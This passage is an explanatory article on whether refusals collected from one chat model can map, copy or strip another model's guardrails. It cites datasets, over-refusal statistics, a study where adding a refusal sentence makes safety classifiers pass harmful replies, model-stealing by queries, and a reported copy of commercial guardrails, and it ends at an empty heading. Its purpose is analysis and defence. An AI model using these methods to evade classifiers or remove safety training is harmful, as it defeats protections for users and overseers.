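# Can a teacher model's refusals be harvested to map and remove a student's guardrails?

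## What refusals are and how they could be harvested

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines all or part of a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse because their developers trained them to, mainly to keep them from helping with violence, fraud, hacking or making weapons. The person asking learns from each refusal that the system declines that request in that wording. Harvesting means sending thousands of requests and noting which ones the system declines, which produces a rough record of its limits. It is much less clear whether such a record helps anyone find and remove the limits of another model.

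### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model picks up a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report*). The result is a base model. It can continue almost any text, including text about poisons or picking locks unless the developer filtered out such material beforehand, and it has no settled habit of refusing requests.

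That habit comes from safety training, part of the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In the simplest method, described by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on harmful requests paired with refusals. Each example shifts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to make refusals of similar requests more likely. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, describe two other methods. Developers can add a chain of reasoning to each example that justifies the decision to refuse or help, or they can use preference training, which presents two replies to the same request and pushes the model toward the better one and away from the worse. In a closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate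 the model's replies and training rewards the kind they rate highly. Many developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them.

Under all of these methods, the model generalizes from examples rather than following a stored list of forbidden topics, and its limits show only in its behavior. The refusal boundary, the line between the requests a system answers and those it declines, is therefore to some degree a simplification. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may decline a borderline request once and answer it the next time.

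A second kind of guardrail, the classifier, sits outside the model. It is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that reads the user's request or the model's reply and blocks what it identifies as harmful. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one is triggered, a less capable model answers instead and the service tells the user. Classifiers can be removed without changing the model behind them. For example, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

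A classifier can miss harmful content (a false negative) or block harmless content (a false positive), and a developer who fears false negatives will accept more false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. Anyone who harvested refusals from such a system would be recording the outer edge of this margin, which lies some way before the point where the developer thinks danger begins.

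Large developers combine both kinds of guardrail because one may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence-in-depth in *International AI Safety Report*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the company trained in an ability to shift the model's "refusal boundary" so that the model declines more for users flagged as potentially high risk.

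This layering complicates any harvest. A saved refusal does not always show which layer produced it. A trained-in habit might pass to another model through the text of the replies, but a classifier is a separate program and cannot be passed on this way. When a weaker model answers instead, part of the record is that model's text. A person harvesting through a suspicious-looking account may also be mapping a boundary that ordinary users never meet.

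### Distillation and access

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student behaves like the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones that keep much of the original's ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes this authorized practice from adversarial distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's outputs covertly or against its terms of use. The main concern in the brief is that the student acquires the teacher's abilities without the accompanying safety measures.

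That worry concerns refusals that fail to reach the student. The idea that refusals are worth collecting for their own sake is separate and needs its own evidence. An outsider who wants to copy a teacher's skill at mathematics, for example, sends it mathematics problems, and for them a refusal is a wasted query.

What outsiders can do with a model depends on how they can access it. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At some levels in between, the company lets customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines.

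Through a service, a person sends and receives text. The provider can log and screen the traffic, close the account, or replace the model overnight, in which case refusals collected earlier describe a model no longer in use. A person who has the weights can run the model on private hardware with no classifier around it, read its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply), and fine-tune it freely. The developer cannot recall the copy. The most important combination here is a teacher behind a service and an open-weight student, because the collector is then using refusals from a model they cannot alter in the hope of changing one they can.

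### Four uses for a collection of refusals

Suppose a company trains its model never to discuss chess openings. When a user asks what White should play against the Sicilian Defense, the model replies that it cannot talk about openings, but it will explain how to checkmate with a king and a rook. A second company has released an open-weight model that also refuses to discuss openings. Someone asks the first model, the teacher, ten thousand chess questions and saves every reply, hoping to use them to get the second model, the student, to talk about the Sicilian.

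The collector can treat the replies as labels, marking the Sicilian question as refused and the rook question as answered. With enough labels, the collector can train a surrogate, a model that predicts whether the teacher would refuse a question it has never received, without access to the teacher's internals. The instructive questions are those near the boundary between what the teacher answers and what it refuses, such as how the Sicilian got its name or a request to discuss a position from the twelfth move. The labels can also be finer than refused and answered. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. A good surrogate is in effect a map of the teacher's boundary, but building one does not change the student.

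The collector can also use refusals to decide which exchanges to delete. If the collector trains the student on all ten thousand exchanges, the student sees the Sicilian question followed by an apology and may learn to apologize too. To avoid this, the collector deletes every exchange in which the teacher declined and trains on the rest. Deletion keeps new refusals out of the student, but it does not obviously remove any that the student's developer put there earlier.

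Another use requires the student's weights. The collector runs the Sicilian question and the rook question through the student, along with many others of each sort, and compares the internal activations. If the two groups differ consistently, the difference may show where refusal happens inside the model. One candidate is called the refusal direction. Defenders make the same comparison. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a simple classifier, trained on equal numbers of refused and answered examples, that predicts refusal from a model's internal states. The same work goes on to repair the safety training of reasoning models. In the chess case, however, the activations come from the student, and the teacher's record contributes at most a list of questions that might produce them.

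Finally, a refusal can serve as the worse reply in preference training, which pairs a worse reply with a better one. For the Sicilian question, the collector would mark the teacher's apology as worse and a helpful answer as better, reversing the order used in ordinary safety training. The technique also has legitimate uses, such as correcting a model that declines to give the chess club's opening hours. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides a refusal into a boilerplate statement that the model will not help and a rationale that explains why. The boilerplate varies little between models, so a teacher's version would probably work no better as a bad example than a handwritten one.

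The four uses depend on the teacher to very different degrees. Mapping the teacher's boundary requires the teacher's refusals. Deletion involves them only because the collector chose to train on that teacher's replies, and a dataset that never contained refusals would work as well. For the internal contrast and the bad examples, the student's own refusals seem adequate, and anyone who has the weights can generate those for the cost of electricity.

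### Four questions for every case

A dataset, a released model or an extraction campaign may bear on one part of the matter and leave the rest untouched. It helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. Can an outsider learn a teacher's refusal boundary by querying it?
2. Does the teacher's boundary predict the student's?
3. Does weakening the student's refusals require the teacher's refusals?
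4. Can a model decline and reveal less?

The two questions can have different answers. The chess collector might predict the teacher's refusals almost perfectly and find that the student's developer objected only to gambits. The map would then be accurate for the teacher but of little help with the student. Some overlap is likely whenever two developers forbid roughly the same things, so a fair test of the second question is whether the teacher's record predicts the student's refusals better than a plain reading of both companies' published rules does.

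The third question requires a comparison that is easy to leave out. If a student refuses less after training on a teacher's data, the training weakened its refusals, but the teacher's refusals may not be the cause. To show that they contributed, one would have to repeat the training without them and get a smaller effect. The fourth question concerns the defender. A model might answer the Sicilian question with general advice about developing pieces but no specific moves, which is the kind of reply OpenAI calls a safe completion. The collector would then have to decide whether to record it as a refusal.

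### What the measures count

Most attack studies report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge deems successful in eliciting undesirable behavior. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Two studies can use the same name for quite different quantities, depending on what they count and what their judge treats as a success.

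A study may report either the share of individual replies that succeed or the share of goals for which at least one reply succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how far these two figures can diverge. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, ninety attempts give a chance of about 60%. One study could therefore report 1% and another 60% for the same model, even though the model is no weaker on the ninetieth attempt than on the first.

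A judge that only matches phrases passes any reply without an apology, including gibberish. Stricter judges grade the content. StrongREJECT, a published scheme, gives a refusal zero. It marks any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, then calculates a score of (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. A vague reply with marks of 2 and 3 scores 0.375, which fails the cutoff of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues apply. This score is still a proxy, since a specific and convincing reply can be wrong.

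A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without doing harm. In a hypothetical test, two models each receive the same 100 harmful requests once, and an expert reads every reply.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90 | 5 |
| Answers, but vaguely or wrongly | 2 | 91 |
| Gives accurate, usable help | 8 | 4 |
| Success rate by phrase-matching | 10% | 95% |
| Success rate by expert reading | 8% | 4% |

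Model B has almost no guardrail left, and phrase-matching makes it look more than nine times as dangerous as Model A. But it gives half as much usable help because it has little knowledge of the restricted subject. A student that has lost its prohibition on chess openings but was never trained on them will answer the Sicilian question with bad moves. A low refusal rate is evidence that a model will answer, but a claim about harm also needs evidence that it can answer well. High refusal rates deserve some suspicion too. Most jailbreaking studies equate refusal with safety, which Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly dispute.

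The other basic measure is over-refusal, which Anthropic defines in its June 2026 documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". Kim and Kim give the example of a model that rightly declines to explain how to shoot someone but also declines to say where one can shoot a good photo. Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of a separate set of harmless requests that the model declines. Without that set, a fall in refusals is hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, and after further training refuses the same 90 harmful requests but only 5 of the harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate has dropped from 60% to 47.5%, even though it still declines every harmful request it declined before.

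## Public datasets of refused and answered requests

Since at least 2023, researchers have published sets of harmless and harmful requests, often with models' replies. Their purposes are mostly defensive, such as finding out which models refuse too much or too little, or training classifiers to block harmful text. But someone collecting this data for hostile purposes would follow the same procedure.

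### Where the requests come from

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the requests in *XSTest* by hand. They wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. A safe question and its unsafe counterpart should fall on opposite sides of the refusal boundary, so a model that reacts to words rather than meaning will get one of them wrong. With its original system prompt, Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

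*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the slow work of writing test requests by hand. A lightly restricted language model wrote harmful requests and reworked them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests in ten categories, including privacy, violence and deception. Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful requests to catch models that answer everything. They also used refusals to select about 1,000 hard cases, which the vote had passed as safe but at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

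Other datasets reuse material from earlier ones. For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues took 16,851 questions from earlier projects in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), Xie, Qi and colleagues pooled ten existing datasets and found that they covered topics unevenly, with self-harm less than a third as common as fraud. A boundary map based on such data would be detailed for some topics and nearly blank for others. Their own dataset has ten requests in each of 44 categories. WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues describe in *WildGuard* (2024), has 92,000 examples. It combines machine-written requests, some plain and some disguised, with real users' messages and items from older safety datasets.

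### Where the replies and labels come from

In XSTest and SORRY-Bench, the replies come from the models under test, so a refusal is evidence of where that model's limits lie. For most of the replies in WildGuardMix, however, Rao and colleagues instructed a model either to refuse or to comply, and kept one reply of each kind for the same request. These replies suited their purpose of training a classifier to recognize harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. But the refusals don't show that the model would have refused without the instruction, so someone hoping to map its limits would learn little from them.

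BeaverTails is even further from a record of refusals. Its replies come from Alpaca-7B, a small early model with weak safety training, and more than 70 crowdworkers labeled them for harm in 14 categories. The dataset has 333,963 labels, the figure usually given for its size, on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, most of which several people judged. Workers marked a little over half as unsafe. The rest include both refusals and other harmless replies, and the labels don't distinguish between them.

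Datasets that do label refusals can define them differently. If a model apologizes, says it cannot help, and then answers anyway, Röttger and colleagues call the response a partial refusal. Xie and colleagues count it as fulfillment if the answer gives substantial help, whatever disclaimers come before it. Merging the two datasets would therefore put contradictory labels in the training data.

The labeler matters too. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human judgments and compared automated judges with them using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance. Matching stock refusal phrases scored 0.37, the general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 0.79, and a small model fine-tuned on some of the human labels scored 0.81. *The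 Instability of Safety* (2025) used two AI judges to sort about 35,000 replies into refusal, partial answer and compliance. The judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, but kappa was only 0.62. The formula implies that they would have agreed on about 71% by chance, because most replies fell into the same class.

Phrase-matching has also become less reliable. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 requests from ten public datasets through six commercial models in August 2026. Phrase-matching overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals, giving a rate of 32.8% compared with 20.9% when two AI judges had to agree, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because that model tends to decline in conversational language.

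### How far models refuse the same things

The second question was whether the requests a teacher refuses predict the ones a student will refuse. Xie and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from tests of 56 models that are now old. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of the unsafe requests, while eight models, several of them from Mistral, fulfilled more than half. Fulfillment varied as much by subject as by model. On average, the models fulfilled only 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children. Most models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it.

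Jordan's figures are much more recent. The table shows the share of requests that the model itself refused. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, and the other two columns cover requests that their compilers consider harmless.

| Model | XSTest, safe questions | OR-Bench, hard set | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% |
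| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The six models are almost indistinguishable on the easy questions, but on the hard harmless ones the highest rate is more than five times the lowest. Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, two models from the same company, are the furthest apart on those.

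Part of that gap arises because a separate classifier also blocks requests. It stopped another 17.4% of the hard set before Opus 5 had finished replying, and counting those blocks moves Opus 5 from the most permissive of the six models to the third most restrictive. Over the whole screen, the classifier accounted for 794 of Opus 5's refusals and the model for 790, so about half of the refusals harvested from this service would reflect the classifier rather than the model.

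Jordan also retried, four more times per model, the requests outside the harmful sets that the model had refused. Depending on the model, 1.9%–15.0% of these requests drew at least one refusal and at least one answer. A looser rule for replies on which the judges disagreed raises the range to 21.8%–34.5%. Most refusals are therefore stable, but a collector who asks only once will mislabel a fair number of the requests nearest the boundary, where accuracy matters most.

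Models with similar overall refusal rates can also refuse different kinds of requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in groups of three. Each group kept the task the same and varied only how dangerous the protein's source was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 65.8% of requests overall, including 97% of those to write analysis scripts and 57% of those to predict a protein's structure. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% overall, but just under half of the scripting requests and most of those that involved designing something. The paper also reports that DeepSeek R1's refusals correlate negatively with those of the Claude models, though this is weaker evidence because R1 refused only 0.3% of requests.

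Their comparison of successive Claude versions shows how quickly a map of refusals can go out of date. By majority verdict over five attempts, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 agreed on all 141 requests. Opus 4.7 refused 23 that both had answered and answered none that they had refused, so a record of Opus 4.5's verdicts would have been wrong about 16% of requests for Opus 4.7. Nearly all the Claude refusals cited safety policy in similar terms, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of filtering around the model rather than case-by-case judgment within it.

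*FalseReject* (2025) measures overlap most directly. For each pair among seven models, it reports the share of requests refused by one model that the other also refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Both percentages count the same shared refusals, so Claude must have refused about 87% as many requests as GPT-4.5 (0.67/0.77).

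Whether 67% is a good prediction rate depends on how often Claude refuses in general. If Claude declined 60% of the whole pool, knowing that GPT-4.5 had declined a request would raise the estimated chance of Claude declining it only from 60% to 67%. If Claude declined 20% of the pool, the same knowledge would more than triple the estimate. HarmBench is the extreme case because Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of it, so a teacher's record could hardly improve on guessing that Haiku refuses everything there.

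This makes one model's refusals a rather poor guide to another's. Models agree mostly on flagrant requests, where a collector doesn't need a guide, and often disagree on the requests where one would be useful. Some of the disagreement can also be predicted from published rules, without querying a model. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o had begun to answer questions about adult topics while still refusing to write erotica, as OpenAI's rules of May 2024 prescribed. None of these comparisons tests a teacher's record against the published rules, so a modest benefit from using the record remains possible. The overlap in *FalseReject* is large enough that it would be surprising if there were no benefit.

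### The refusal-cue shortcut

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) studies classifiers trained on data of this kind. Its results are discouraging for a collector who hopes that a classifier can learn the rule behind the refusals from enough examples.

An audit of two training sets examined how their refusals are labeled. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful requests, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". The labels may all be correct, but they fit two rules equally well. A classifier could learn to check whether a reply contains harmful help, or it could learn that a reply containing a refusal is safe. The second rule is simpler, and it is never wrong about a refusal in WildGuardMix, so training does nothing to discourage it.

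To see which rule classifiers had learned, Feng and colleagues took replies that human annotators had judged harmful and inserted a sentence of refusal, leaving the harmful content exactly as it was. The right verdict is still "harmful". They tested nine classifiers from six families, using three different refusal sentences, and counted a failure when at least one of the three changed a verdict from harmful to unharmful. In symbols, the failure rate is

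(1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*x*∈*D*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *I*(*x*, *p*),

where *D* is the set of harmful replies and *I*(*x*, *p*) is 1 if sentence *p* flips the verdict on reply *x* and 0 otherwise. These are the rates on the test portion of WildGuardMix, which has 282 harmful replies, with the sentence at the start:

| Classifier | Training data | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% |
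| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% |

The figure for WildGuard understates the effect of the added sentence, because the classifier caught only 67.4% of the harmful replies without it, and a reply it had already missed cannot flip. With the sentence added, the classifier missed more than half of the replies it had previously caught.

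Any inserted sentence might change a classifier's verdict, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with three neutral sentences, one of them a fact about geography. These flipped 0.7% of WildGuard's verdicts. On the two Nemotron classifiers, the neutral sentences had almost as much effect as the refusals, which suggests that these classifiers had hardly learned the shortcut. More complete refusals also had a larger effect. The opening words of one refusal flipped 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and the full sentence flipped 21.4%, while a fragment of it that didn't express a refusal flipped none.

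Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the reply did not remove the problem. On a second test set of 394 harmful replies, WildGuard's failure rate reached 59.4%. Smaller versions of a classifier generally did worse than larger ones.

Misclassifying the altered replies as real refusals can explain only some of the flipped harm verdicts. Feng and colleagues checked this using the five of the nine classifiers that also report whether a reply is a refusal. When a harm verdict flipped, the refusal verdict flipped with it in 18.6% to 65.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. In many of the other cases, the classifier still labeled the reply as an answer but rated it harmless.

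The training data are the most likely cause, but the study does not prove it. The nine classifiers also differ in their underlying models and methods, and a clean test would train the same classifier with and without the imbalance. The contrast with Aegis2 supports this explanation. That dataset includes 5,200 added safe replies, which variously decline outright, offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject, so its safe replies no longer share one style. Feng and colleagues also reduced the failures without retraining, by switching off the internal components most involved in the shortcut. Across seven classifiers, this cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely affected ordinary accuracy.

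A harvest from a well-behaved teacher would have the same defect as WildGuardMix, because such a teacher seldom gives a reply that both refuses and does harm. A larger harvest would only strengthen the association between refusal and harmlessness. Stock wording adds to the problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o offered no reason were identical. Such replies show that the model refused but not why. A surrogate given only the requests could not use refusal wording as a shortcut, but it could still rely on alarming vocabulary, much as Llama 2 appears to have done with the can of coke.

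### What a private harvest would add

Anyone who wants to find a student's limits can already download tens of thousands of suitable requests, sorted by subject, and free classifiers that recognize refusals. If the student is an open-weight model, they can run the requests through it and measure what it refuses directly, instead of estimating this from a teacher's refusals.

A new harvest would have two advantages over the public datasets. It would describe one particular teacher as it stands today, including any classifiers around it, which no dataset from 2023 or 2024 can do. It could also use new requests, since the old ones are becoming less informative. Llama 2 wholly or partly refused nearly 60% of XSTest's safe questions, but none of Jordan's six models refused more than 2.8%, so the answers to those questions now reveal very little about where models' boundaries lie.

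Neither advantage lasts long or is hard to match. Jordan, the study's only author, used 45,984 conversations for the screen and another 18,072 to check the refusals, and plans to release the judged outcomes. Most of the models in the study had no fixed version, so repeating it would measure whatever versions the companies were serving at the time. A private collector's data would go out of date for the same reason. Until then, the collector would have a reasonably current picture of the teacher, useful mainly for predicting or imitating the teacher's own guardrails.

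## Copying a commercial guardrail by querying it

Spammers had a reason to learn the limits of spam filters long before chatbots existed. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, much as a guardrail sorts requests into refused and answered. A spammer can test the filter by sending messages to an account it protects. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how many tests it takes to learn a filter's limits.

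### Learning a rule from its answers

The spammer needs only one message that gets through and still sells the product, not a complete map of the filter. Lowd and Meek count the words the spammer has to add or disguise, and compare that number with the fewest changes that would get a message through. How close the spammer can get to this minimum depends on the kind of filter. A linear filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Against such a filter, the spammer can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words.

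No such guarantee exists for rules that combine words in arbitrary ways. Suppose a filter passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else. A spammer who has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying the possibilities one at a time, and *n* words allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations.

Finding a gap can also be much easier than learning the rule. Even for a linear filter, deciding whether a particular word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The spammer doesn't need to answer that question to get a message through with few changes.

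Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 words, the median attack took 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, it took between 9,000 and 25,000. More than half the attacks found a change to the message that was within 17% of the smallest possible. These figures exclude the 16% of attempts on one filter and 28% on the other that never found a word that mattered.

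Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, set out to copy the whole rule. Amazon and a company called BigML hosted customers' models and charged for each prediction, and their services returned a confidence value along with the label. For a common type of model, logistic regression, the confidence is

*f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*x* + *β*)</sup>),

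where *x* is a list of *d* input numbers, *w* holds their weights and *β* is a constant. Rearranging gives ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*, a linear equation with *d* + 1 unknowns. About *d* + 1 queries are therefore enough to solve for the entire model. Tramèr and colleagues copied one of their own models on Amazon exactly, with 650 queries that cost seven cents. A decision tree on BigML took 4,013.

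Copying a model from its labels alone took up to 100 times as many queries as copying it from confidence values. For small neural networks with about 1,100 parameters each, an average of 108,200 queries, or 100 per parameter, produced copies that matched the original on 99.2% of typical inputs. A refusal is much more like a bare label than a confidence value, and chat models have billions of parameters.

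### How much a refusal tells

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a system refuses a request with probability *p*, finding out whether it refused yields on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is 50%. If the system refuses 5% of random requests, each reply yields 0.216 + 0.070, or about 0.29 bits. Ten thousand random requests would then give the collector at most 2,900 bits, which is about 360 bytes and less than the plain text of this paragraph. A refusal that explains which rule applies can carry more, but a stock apology cannot.

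A collector can learn much more from each reply by choosing questions well. Suppose a translation service refuses documents above a certain length, and the limit could lie at any of 1,024 steps. Trying each length in turn would take about 512 questions on average. If the collector instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, every reply rules out half the remaining steps, and only one is left after ten questions. Each reply gives one bit of information because both outcomes are equally likely, so the search takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 questions. If each question had only a 5% chance of refusal, the same search would take at least 35.

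Inconsistent replies make the search longer. If one reply in ten fell on the wrong side of the limit at random, each reply would provide at most 1 − *H*(0.1), or 0.53 bits, and even the best strategy would need about 19 questions.

The search is short because length is a single number and the rule has a single threshold. If the limit also depended on how technical the document is, measured on another scale of 1,024 steps, there would be 1,024 limits to find, which would take 10,240 questions. A third scale of the same size would raise the total to about 10.5 million. Requests to a chatbot differ in topic, detail, stated purpose, tone and what came earlier in the conversation. Lowd and Meek's spammer knew that the filter was based on words, but nobody outside the company has a list of the features that matter for the chatbot.

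Real guardrails are far more regular than this worst case, because similar requests mostly get similar treatment and companies forbid many of the same things. If the surrogate is a chat model with safety training, it already shares much of this regularity, and the collector needs queries only to learn where the target differs. This makes it plausible to copy a guardrail with few queries, but it also makes it hard to tell afterwards how much of the surrogate's success came from them.

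### The attempt on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, report copying the guardrails of the commercial systems ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their surrogate was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They trained it over repeated rounds, using each commercial system's responses to bring its behavior closer to that system's. They report spending less than $85 on queries and reaching a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

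The 92% rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test and does not measure how often the copy refuses what the original refuses. Yao and colleagues tested the models on nine ethical and philosophical dimensions and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall *R* (the share of true positives found) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). After Llama was trained on jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to ignore its limits, the scores ran from 0.93 for DeepSeek to 0.95 for ChatGPT. Two chat models might well agree on such a test without any copying, so the result should be compared with Llama's score before training, which the paper doesn't give.

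The surrogate did not learn mainly from refusals either. The commercial systems graded its replies from 0 to 6, and like Amazon's confidence values, these grades can carry more information than a yes or no. The grades also applied to the surrogate's replies, and a system that gives a refusal the top grade might still have answered the request itself. A provider could stop its model from grading such replies without changing which requests the model refuses.

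Yao and colleagues also trained a version of the surrogate on the systems' own safe replies, which is much closer to harvesting. This version did worse than the graded one, and GPT-4o judged its output more harmful in all six tests, which covered three systems and two sets of prompts. This is the study's best evidence on whether refusals help someone copy a guardrail, and it suggests that much of the surrogate's success came from the grades.

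Even the graded version was often much worse than the originals. The table gives toxicity scores from two automated judges, where lower scores mean less harmful output. The prompts in the second set are injections, which try to override a system's earlier instructions.

| System | Prompts | Llama Guard: original | Llama Guard: surrogate | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
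| ChatGPT | Jailbreaks | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek | Jailbreaks | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 | Jailbreaks | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | Injections | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| DeepSeek | Injections | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 | Injections | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

On jailbreaks, Llama Guard rated the copy of ChatGPT eight times as toxic as ChatGPT. On injections, GPT-4o rated all three copies as slightly safer than the originals. But as with the models in RefusalBench, two systems with similar averages can refuse different requests.

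Yao and colleagues also tested how well the surrogates separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The copy of ChatGPT caught 85% of the malicious prompts in the jailbreak test, and 94% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. The published figures are consistent with a test of 200 malicious and 200 harmless prompts, in which it missed 30 attacks and flagged 10 harmless prompts. When they trained a surrogate on jailbreaks and tested it on injections, or the reverse, it missed between 25% and 33% of attacks. These tests seem to use the datasets' own labels as the right answers, so they show that the surrogate detects attacks fairly well, but not that it flags the same prompts that ChatGPT refuses. A better test would check whether the copy of ChatGPT predicts ChatGPT's refusals more accurately than DeepSeek's, but the paper's cross-tests change only the prompts, not the system.

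A copy could agree with the original on most refusals and still fail near the boundary. Suppose 95% of requests are easy and a copy matches the original on all of them, but does no better than chance on the other 5%. It will agree with the original 97.5% of the time and be useless for the hard cases. If a system refuses only 5% of requests, a copy that never refuses agrees with it 95% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues' copies of neural networks had a mild form of this problem. They were wrong on 0.8% of typical inputs and 1.8% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole range, probably because typical inputs lay far from the boundaries.

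A rough copy of a guardrail may be enough to find a gap in it. Tramèr and colleagues mention research from the same period in which surrogates matched only about 80% of a network's decisions but still produced inputs that also fooled the original. Yao and colleagues give jailbreaking as one motive for copying a guardrail but don't test whether their surrogates help with it.

Nor did they remove a guardrail from any model. The training aimed to give Llama a stronger one.

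### Which guardrail does a copy imitate?

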